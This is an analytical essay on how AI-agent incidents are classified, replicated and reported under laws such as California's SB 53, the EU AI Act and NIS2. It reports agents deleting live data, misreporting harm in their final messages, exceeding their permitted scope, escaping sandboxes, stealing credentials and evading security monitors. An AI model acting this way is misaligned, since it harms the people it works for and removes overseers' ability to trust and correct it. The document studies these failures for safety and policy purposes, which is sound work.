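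Security teams have long had a format that allows several causes. VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, describes a breach by its actors, actions, assets and attributes (how the breach affected the assets). The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* explains that each of the four can have more than one value. There are seven kinds of action, including hacking, misuse and error, and VERIS's *Threat Actions* notes that most incidents will involve several. One record can therefore contain both an outsider's intrusion and an employee's mistake. Verizon, a telecoms company, uses VERIS in its yearly breach report. When an intrusion passes through one victim to another, the company's researchers make two linked entries. Verizon's *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us* explains that separate entries keep attention on the different protection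 each victim needs.

The weak point of VERIS is that it has no obvious place for an AI agent making its own choices. In the basic questions of the VERIS guide, the actor can be external, internal, partner or unknown. An analyst could enter Replit's deletion as an error or as misuse, but neither entry would show that software made the decision.

Kumar and colleagues have coded the Replit deletion themselves. The other rows below apply each scheme's rules to it.

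| Scheme | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| MIT tracker | Lack of intent, severity, possible causes | Disobedience and a bad set-up share one intent label |
| Agent Incident Registry | Real data loss, the agent's degree of independence, several mechanisms | The agent's level of tool access, unknown in all 487 records |
| Ezell and colleagues | The set-up, the permissions and the agent's decision, linked in a chain | Any link for which nobody has released the logs |
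| VERIS | Several actions and the affected data | The fact that an AI agent chose the action |

The easiest way to get a record that can hold all three origins would probably be to add "AI agent" to VERIS's list of actors. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue instead that AI security incidents need their own taxonomy, partly because incidents involving an attacker require different information from those with other causes. They are right that the information differs, since a record of an attack should describe the exploit. But a separate form requires somebody to decide that an event is a security incident before recording it, and at Hugging Face and OpenAI that decision changed during the investigation. Adding security fields to a common form would avoid this problem.

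### What ROGUE-AI found in 253 reports

ROGUE-AI, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2026, catalogues agent incidents and tries to reproduce them. Its AI agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and found 253. They compared each record with the most detailed source they could open. They confirmed 168 records unchanged and another 76 after corrections. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. In one of the two, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found that human error was the cause.

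Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for replication because an action the agent chose had caused the harm and reproducing it would not require training a model. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, so their figures don't cover operations like the 2025 espionage campaign.

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in real use. Of these 72, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, in the 89 cases where researchers demonstrated an attack on a real product, 88 involved an adversary and 76 were prompt injections. Security demonstrations therefore give a poor idea of what has gone wrong with agents in practice, where the most common harm was lost data.

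The proportion of incidents without an attacker depends heavily on which incidents a catalogue includes. It is 86% in ROGUE-AI's 72 cases. In the Agent Incident Registry, 81 records describe real harm from a generative AI system that acted, and Kumar and colleagues class only 34 of them (42%) as safety failures. ROGUE-AI excludes malicious owners, which may explain part of the gap. Its later cut-off may also contribute, because the number of eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Both catalogues also depend on what people choose to publish, so neither percentage is a rate for agents in general.

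When a report names several causes, ROGUE-AI records the one closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes the wrong database after receiving an unclear task, the cause is labelled "wrong target", which leaves out the unclear task. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised this habit of concentrating on the last step before the harm.

The rule also hides how often agents had too much power. Labellers could choose "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applied. The label means that an agent took a drastic step without the confirmation or limit a human process would require. Labellers chose it for 21 of the 72 real-world harms, but excessive authority probably contributed to more, because many of the 23 "wrong target" cases would have done less damage if the agent had needed permission.

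Two AI models from different companies labelled each incident independently. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.65, on whether an agent's decision had caused the harm, to 0.88, on the type of adversary. A third model settled disagreements on 134 incidents. One of the researchers read a random 30 and agreed with the final labels for adversary and root cause in all of them.

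The third model later relabelled the 72 real-world harms without seeing the existing labels. Its labels matched the existing ones on whether there was an attacker for 66 harms, and on the root cause for 55. Even if all six disagreements about attackers were mistakes in the same direction, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have had no attacker. The finding that most of these harms had no attacker is therefore fairly secure, but the counts for particular root causes are less reliable.

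### Rebuilding incidents with and without the blamed cause

An incident catalogue can only repeat the causes given in reports. To test whether those causes were correct, Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each replication pairs an offline environment containing the reported hazard with a matched control that lacks only that hazard.

In the Replit replication, a user asks an agent to repair a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's tests share a database with the live site, and starting them recreates one of the database's tables. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. A program inspects the database afterwards, so the result does not depend on the agent's account of what it did. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's Gemini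 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

The effect of a hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of finding it already there. Companies that let tests share a live database may be careless in other ways, so comparing them with more careful companies would mix the effects of several causes. Building two environments that differ in one respect avoids this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%). The difference, 17.7 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the hazards on that model.

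Across the five main models, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% without it. In the replication of the Medicare portal breach, agents entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the hazard and none of 30 without it. For the Hugging Face intrusion, Wang and colleagues could recreate only the first step, in which agents began using a message board. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of 35 agents without the key they needed posted requests there. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted.

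Wang and colleagues designed the controls so that even a deliberately reckless agent could do no harm, and checked that this held, so the near-zero control rates are largely a result of the design. The 18% to 33% range is more informative because it shows that current models still often make the reported mistakes when the situation allows them.

Wang and colleagues also count 89% of the replications as reproducing the reported harm, but that figure includes later attempts that used older, weaker models or restored missing details. In the original runs, the five main models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Twelve replications never reproduced it, mostly because the reports included too little about what led up to the harmful step.

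If harm disappears when a hazard is removed, the hazard mattered, but it may not have been enough to cause the harm alone. The five models wiped the records in about half of the Replit sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them, even in 60 repeated sessions with the shared database. The deletion needed both a dangerous set-up and a model that would go ahead, so a company could have prevented it by changing either.

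Wang and colleagues ran a further experiment to look for several causes within the same session. They took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the decision that began the harm in each, and had the model make it five more times. They then repeated this with one change at a time, such as removing the user's request for the step, adding a warning about the hazard or deleting text written by an attacker. They counted a change as revealing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

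At least one change passed this test in 118 sessions, and two or more did in 62. Asking for the harmful step was a cause in 63 sessions, never having seen the hazard in 53, and an attacker's text in 13. In 42 other sessions, the model nearly always repeated the harmful step, and no single change, even a warning immediately before the step, halved the harm. Those 42 sessions come closest to autonomous misbehaviour, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of them.

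In the replications they had each failed most often, the models caused harm in 85–98% of sessions. Restating the user's rule only reduced this to 67–80%. Adding a note after each tool output that named both the hazard and its consequence reduced it to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. But someone has to know about a hazard already to write such a specific warning, and then it may be easier to remove the hazard.

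### Separating the attempt from the opening

An agent that tries to leave its permitted scope may find the way blocked. Counting only successful escapes makes a restrained agent in a badly protected system look the same as a reckless agent in a well-protected one. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates the two with a simple product:

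e = a × b

Here, *a* is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt at a given point, *b* is the probability that the environment lets such an attempt succeed, and *e* is the probability of an out-of-scope effect. As an invented example, if an agent makes such an attempt 20% of the time and half of its attempts succeed, *e* is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%. Halving either *a* or *b* reduces *e* to 5%.

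Two evaluations that Bouke analysed show why it helps to count attempts separately from violations. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended in a violation. In the other, a model made attempts in 23 of 25 runs (92%) but succeeded in only 3 (12%), because its environment blocked most of the attempts. Someone who saw only the violations would have thought the second model was safer, even though it attempted prohibited actions more often.

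Bouke warns that the product does not separate the agent's causal contribution from that of its surroundings. An agent may try more often because it sees an opportunity, or less often after several failures. Its choice of method also affects whether it succeeds. The value of *a* in one environment is therefore not enough to infer what the same agent would do in another.

The formula describes one attempt, but agents can keep trying. In Bouke's model, each attempt may finish the task properly, end in a safe stop, produce an out-of-scope effect or lead to another attempt. If the task is impossible and nobody intervenes, the eventual probability of an escape is *e* divided by the sum of *e* and the probability of a safe stop. If both are 10% per attempt, half of such runs will eventually end in an escape. If a better way to give up raises the probability of a safe stop to 30%, a quarter will,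 even though the agent is just as likely to escape on each attempt. A broken exit command, like the one in Anthropic's test of an early Claude Opus 4.6, can therefore be a cause in its own right.

To see whether published evidence could supply these numbers, Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 agent evaluations. In 20 of the incidents, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect, and 19 involved an open route to the internet. Six involved tasks that could not be completed within the permitted scope. In 13, the agent continued instead of stopping, and five reports did not mention stopping.

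Blocked attempts are less likely to become published incidents, so the 20 out of 22 does not mean that most environments let most attempts through. The reports also did not give the number of failed attempts before a success, so neither *a* nor *b* can be calculated from them. Evaluations could do better because testers can log everything, but only 23 of the 102 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 12 of those did so only partly.

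The reports were also hard to classify. Two readers working independently agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the agent could have finished its task legitimately. Most disagreements arose because one reader inferred an answer where the other wrote "unknown". Stating the answer in each report would remove most of that guesswork.

### When a forgotten rule meets an available action

To show how two causes interact, an experiment must test each alone, both together and neither. ROGUE-AI takes one cause away, which cannot show an interaction. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations in a simulated workplace where agents carried out legitimate tasks, such as sorting email or releasing software. No attacker was present, and the agents always had a permitted way to finish.

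The experiment varied whether agents were under pressure to finish, whether they worked from a summary of their earlier activity that omitted the limits on what they were allowed to do, and whether they had access to a tool that could take an unauthorised action. The project consisted of 1,800 runs of five models, and 1,200 of these covered every combination of the three conditions. The table combines the runs with and without pressure, so each cell represents 300 runs.

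| | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can see its limits | 0% | 9.3% |
| Summary omits the limits | 0% | 55% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which an agent did something unauthorised. The two zeros follow from the design, because no unauthorised action existed in those runs. If the effects of the two conditions had added up, the combination would have produced 9.3%, but it produced 55%. The other 45.7 percentage points come from their interaction. Ying and colleagues conclude that neither condition alone produces "substantial" loss of control, which is fair, although 28 violations in 300 runs by agents that could see the rules is too many to ignore.

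Pressure had a much smaller effect. When both other conditions were present, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%, and one of the five models behaved slightly better under pressure.

In ten further kinds of work, with all three conditions present, agents broke their limits in 62% of 250 runs. With the limits restored, they broke none in another 250 runs, even though they could still take the unauthorised action. Summarising alone did not cause violations. In a comparison across four of the ten settings, agents committed no violations when the summaries kept the limits, but did so in 87% of runs when the summaries left them out.

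The researchers removed the agents' instructions on purpose, so these results show what happens after such a loss but not how often ordinary software causes one. It has happened at least once. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant built on OpenClaw that condensed its record of a conversation, lost an instruction to only suggest deletions, and deleted more than 200 emails. Such a case has two causes, the technical fault that lost the instruction and the agent's choice of a drastic action that nobody had requested. GPT-5.6-luna did not repeat the deletion in any of 30 replicated sessions, so losing an instruction does not make the harm inevitable.

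### Why shares of blame can add up to 200%

Managers may want to know what percentage of the harm each cause produced. Experiments that remove causes may not answer this, because the resulting percentages need not add up to 100%.

In an invented example, 40 companies lose data through their office agents in one year. Each leak requires both a malicious email and an agent with permission to send messages. Blocking the emails would have prevented all 40 leaks, so the emails account for 100% of the harm. Removing the permission would also have prevented all 40, so the permission accounts for 100% too. The two shares add up to 200% because each leak is counted under both causes.

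The total can also be too low. If an intruder and a misconfigured agent each leak the same data, removing only one of them would not prevent the leak, so each accounts for 0% of the harm.

Real experiments also produce totals above 100%. In the study by Ying and colleagues, removing the unauthorised action reduces violations from 55% to zero, a 100% reduction. Restoring the limits reduces them to 9.3%, an 83% reduction. Together the two causes account for 183%. In ROGUE-AI's step-by-step experiment, the seven types of cause appear 207 times across 118 sessions, so their shares add up to 175%.

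One way to make the shares add up to 100% is to introduce the causes in every possible order and average what each adds. For the figures from Ying and colleagues, this method attributes 32.2 of the 55 percentage points to the available action and 22.8 to the missing limits, or about 59% and 41% of the harm. These numbers could help two parties split a bill, but they are a poor guide to repairs. A company that read 59% as the benefit of removing the dangerous tool would underestimate that benefit, because no violations occurred in the experiment without the tool. To guide repairs, a record should give the result of removing each cause separately, without adding the percentages together.

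## Reporting laws that sort incidents by origin

The law may give a company only 24 hours to report an incident, while researchers can label one months later. Within 24 hours, the company may not know whether an attacker, a fault or an AI agent acting on its own caused the harm. Requiring it to pick one origin could therefore produce misleading reports. An incident can also go unreported because it caused less harm than the law requires for a report.

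California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act place reporting duties on AI developers. The EU's NIS2 directive and a planned US federal rule place them mainly on organisations whose systems have been breached.

### California's four kinds of incident

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines frontier models by the very large amount of computing used to train them. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of incident. The last column of the table matches these to the three origins only approximately, because the law does not use those categories.

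| Kind of incident | What else the law requires | Closest origin |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | Attack |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | A single incident on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Any |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Autonomous misbehaviour |
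| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Autonomous misbehaviour |

An incident qualifies if it is "any of the following", so one incident can be of more than one kind. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that recruits a person to smuggle out its weights. If somebody were injured in such a case, the developer could report both unauthorised access and loss of control. The definition of catastrophic risk also allows for several causes, since the model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm.

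The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. It does not have to state a cause, so a developer that does not know the cause can still file on time. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to.

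Not knowing the cause is a bigger problem when the developer is deciding whether it has anything to report. To recognise the fourth kind of incident, the developer must already know that the model was being deceptive and that the episode shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that reports are supposed to produce this sort of information, so the law should not require developers to have it before they report.

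New York's RAISE Act has the same weakness. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. But Arnold and Llerena found that it defines a critical safety incident exactly as California's law and a similar Illinois law do. The insurance publisher IRMI's list of what a New York report contains also has the same four items as California's.

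The governor's signing terms, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), let a developer describe the limits of what it knows about an incident if an unaffiliated third party modified the model. This would suit a case in which an attacker retrained a model and the original developer could not tell which behaviour the attacker had intended.

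### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results. An AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving it, must lead "directly or indirectly" to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

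One incident can have several of these results, and the definition applies whether or not anyone meant to cause them. The word "indirectly" also allows for other causes, such as an attacker's message or an operator's mistake.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but it covers only a separate duty for high-risk systems.

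The code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets reporting deadlines. The first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, followed by a final report within 60 days (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

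Under the code, the first report describes the chain of events as far as the company knows it, and the root cause analysis can come later. That analysis must cover the factors that contributed to the model's harmful outputs, including the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. For a hijacked agent, the company could therefore list the attacker's hidden text, the missing filter and the model's compliance with the text. Of the rules compared here, the code is the best suited to incidents with several causes, but only the companies that signed it have committed to follow it.

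### Laws that ask about malice

NIS2 applies to organisations such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers. When one of them has a significant incident, it must send an early warning within 24 hours that states, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. A fuller notification follows within 72 hours and can correct the early warning. A final report is due one month after that notification and must include the "type of threat or root cause" likely to have triggered the incident.

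The final report can name more than one cause, because the directive sets only its minimum contents. But the singular "root cause" and the word "triggered" encourage an organisation to name only the last step before the harm. An organisation that is unsure can give the likely cause. If the incident is still going on, the organisation can send a progress report and finish the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

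Suspected malice can also decide whether a provider must report a small data leak. Under a 2024 Commission regulation that applies NIS2 to digital services, an incident at a cloud provider is significant, and therefore reportable, if a "suspectedly malicious" action has compromised customers' data, however few customers are affected. Without that suspicion, the compromise must affect more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than one million of them, whichever is smaller. Other triggers, such as large financial losses, apply regardless of the incident's origin.

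The US rule comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that it would require companies to report when they become victims of cyber incidents. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In July 2026, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) gave September as the expected date for the final rule. On 4 September, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) still described the final rule as pending.

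CISA's 2024 proposal relies less on origin than the EU regulation. It covers incidents with serious effects on a company's systems or operations "regardless of cause", so its categories can overlap. A victim would have to describe what it knew about the weaknesses exploited and anyone it believed responsible. Under the 2022 Act, it would also have to send a supplement whenever it obtained substantial new or different information, whereas California lets the developer decide whether to amend its report.

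### The July 2026 intrusion under each law

The table shows how each law applies to the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. In the table, OpenAI's deadlines run from 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face's run from 13 July, when it cut the agents off. If Hugging Face knew before then that the intrusion was serious, its deadlines would have been earlier.

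| Law | Who would report, and to whom | Deadline | Most likely heading | Was there a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | OpenAI, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | Deception of the developer | No, according to a state official |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI, to a new New York state office | 23 July | Deception of the developer | No, because it was not yet in force |
| AI Act and code | OpenAI, to the EU's AI Office | 25 July under the code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Disputed by lawyers; the Commission has not decided |
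| NIS2 | Hugging Face, to its national authority or response team | 14 July, 16 July and 16 August | Data compromised by a suspectedly malicious action | Yes, if Hugging Face counts as a covered cloud provider (legal interpretation) |
| CIRCIA | Hugging Face, to CISA | 16 July | Substantial cyber incident | No, because there was no final rule |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). Arnold and Llerena had been more cautious in July. They ruled out the first three kinds of incident because nobody was hurt and the damage was far too small, but only doubted that the fourth applied.

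Sources disagree about why the fourth kind might not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law's text excludes only deception that appears in a test designed to elicit it, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena make a stronger objection, that an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is poor evidence of a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

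They also noted that, in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke, METR's investigation supplied some of the missing evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported METR's finding that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer, but it does not show how much the risk of catastrophe had risen. Because the 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, new evidence could arguably create a duty to report weeks after the incident, though no authority has said that it did here.

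Hugging Face could itself have reported the intrusion to California, since the online portal of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, accepts reports from the public. But the office is only required to review reports from developers.

NIS2 would have handled Hugging Face's mistake about who was behind the intrusion reasonably well. The company could have reported suspected malice on 14 and 16 July, then corrected this in August, because OpenAI had identified its own models on 21 July. But the final report would have been due ten days before OpenAI and METR published their findings about impossible tasks, training and the imagined grader. Unless Hugging Face could argue that the incident was ongoing, its report would probably have covered the stolen credentials and software flaws but not why the agents sought them. The code allows updates and a final report up to 60 days after the incident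 is resolved, which would have given the company time to include those findings.

### The dispute over the AI Act's research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the intrusion outside the Act's reporting regime. The Next Web also notes that the duties begin once a model is on the market, and that the research model mainly responsible for the intrusion was never placed there.

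The exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that powered a small share of the agents. If OpenAI had placed it on the EU market, the Act could cover those agents but not the others, even though they all worked together. Anthropic's four incidents raise the same question, because two of them involved internal or early versions of models.

The Act does not exempt testing in "real-world conditions", but it defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even though the agents reached real companies. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's recitals, which say that providers of the most capable models should manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the research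 model probably falls within the exemption as written.

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers in August 2026, a year after their duties began, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

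In a speech in Dublin that month, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to providers of the most advanced models. She did not name OpenAI or Anthropic. The office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission can examine this accidental side of the incidents without deciding whether the agents misbehaved.

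By December the Commission had confirmed that it was assessing replies from both companies, and said it had "only sent requests for information". Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such failures. The Commission's requests leave that question open, because a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

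OpenAI has filed a report with the Commission on another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. The filing does not show that OpenAI accepts the Commission's authority over its tests. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can file one as a precaution.

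### Exclusive categories or high thresholds?

The removal test applies to laws as well as to incidents. If California had merged its four kinds of incident into one but kept the same thresholds, OpenAI would still have had no clear duty to report the intrusion. If the state had kept the four kinds but dropped the injury requirement for loss of control, OpenAI would very probably have had to report it, so the gap comes from the threshold.

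Lawmakers chose that threshold through amendments that limited some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required a report within 72 hours when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including when a model autonomously did something no user had requested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, but by September, Pho reports, he was calling the choice of the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI, which had fought SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

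The other gaps in July had different causes. The RAISE Act and the federal rule were not yet in force, and the AI Act may not have applied, depending on whether a model was on the market. The gaps in the five laws did not arise because the intrusion had more than one origin.

Origin could still matter in a smaller case. Suppose an office agent at a cloud provider publishes the files of 1% of the provider's EU customers, with no attacker involved. Unless another trigger applies, the provider might not have to report this under NIS2, but it would have to if an intruder had published the same files. One reason to be stricter about intruders is that they may strike other companies, which need a warning. But companies that run the same agent need a warning too, because it could do the same thing there.

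Lower thresholds would produce many more reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could first send a simple notice and provide details once they have dealt with the incident. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, since a date and a short summary would explain little.

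Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish agents' traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Traces would help investigators distinguish a bad instruction from an agent's own decision. But publishing them in full could reveal stolen credentials or working attack methods, so it would be safer to give regulators the complete traces and publish an edited version.

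## How courts and insurers treat harm with mixed causes

A criminal court has to decide what the accused did and intended, and an insurer has to decide whether to pay, whereas a reporting law can let a report leave the cause of an incident blank. Courts and insurers developed rules for mixed causes long before AI agents existed. Two self-spreading programs, released in 1988 and 2017, tested how well those rules apply to computers.

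### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, began writing a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He wanted to expose weak network security by exploiting flaws he had found. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his federal appeal, describes how he tried to keep the worm inconspicuous. Several copies on one machine would slow it down, so the worm checked for an existing copy and normally moved on if it found one. Because Morris feared that programmers would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

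Morris underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. After he released it on 2 November, computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

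The break-ins were deliberate and the copying rate was a miscalculation, so the crashes were partly an attack and partly an accident. They probably would not have happened if either cause had been missing.

A jury convicted Morris under a law that punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and causes at least $1,000 in losses by doing damage or blocking their use. On appeal, he argued that the government also had to prove he intended the damage. The court held that it only had to prove he intended the access. An earlier version of the law had stated the mental requirement separately for the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress stated it only once, beside the access. Congress had also chosen the word "intentionally" to protect people who access someone else's files by mistake. Morris had some support in committee reports that described the law's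 target as people who intentionally damage data, but the court gave more weight to the statute's wording and history. It upheld his conviction, and his sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

An intruder therefore could not escape conviction by showing that the damage was an accident. The legal scholar Kerr notes that later defendants also argued that they meant to get in but not to cause damage. Congress has since divided the offence. The later text, in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, makes intentional damage a separate offence, and the statute has other offences for intruders who cause damage recklessly or unintentionally.

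The reasoning in *Morris* would apply to a thief who hijacks an agent to steal a password and finds that it has also deleted a database. The thief meant to break in, and might be guilty even without having told the agent to delete anything. That reasoning is much harder to apply to the intrusion at Hugging Face, because no person intended the access. Congress wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access from the crime, and an OpenAI engineer accused of it would presumably rely on that.

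### NotPetya and the war exclusion

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through companies' networks. Intruders had broken into the Ukrainian maker of M.E.Doc, accounting software that companies used to send tax data to Ukraine's government, and had hidden a backdoor in the software's updates that gave them access to customers' systems. Claims Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) describes NotPetya as malware attributed to Russia and meant to destabilise Ukraine, which ended up affecting thousands of companies worldwide.

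The US drug company Merck received the altered updates through a server in Ukraine. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). The program reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the largest oil producer. Whoever released it may not have wanted that, so some of the damage may have been accidental, as with the Morris worm.

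Merck had "all risks" property insurance with limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies excluded loss "caused by hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Most of the insurers refused to pay. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya. Many of the insurers later settled, but eight continued to dispute $699,475,000, just under 40% of Merck's total cover.

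These insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but wanted the courts to read "hostile" as broadly as possible. An insurers' trade association argued that "hostile" covered any unfriendly act by a state. The trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It found that the wording had barely changed in many years, although both sides knew that cyberattacks, some of them by states, had become common. Because the insurers could have rewritten the exclusion but had not, the court held that Merck was entitled to assume it applied only to traditional warfare.

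The appeal court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required some military action (Claims Journal, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*, 2023). The exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a non-military company, whether a government or a private group was responsible (PropertyCasualty360, 2023). The trial court therefore never had to settle the parties' dispute over who had released NotPetya.

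New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the parties settled on 3 January 2024, just before the scheduled oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential, so it is not publicly known how much of the $699 million Merck received.

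For more than five years, almost $700 million depended on whether the event was "hostile or warlike". The label allowed no middle position, such as paying only for the damage the attackers had not intended. The dispute also did not help explain why one accounting server could expose 10,000 machines in 90 seconds, which Merck's engineers needed to know.

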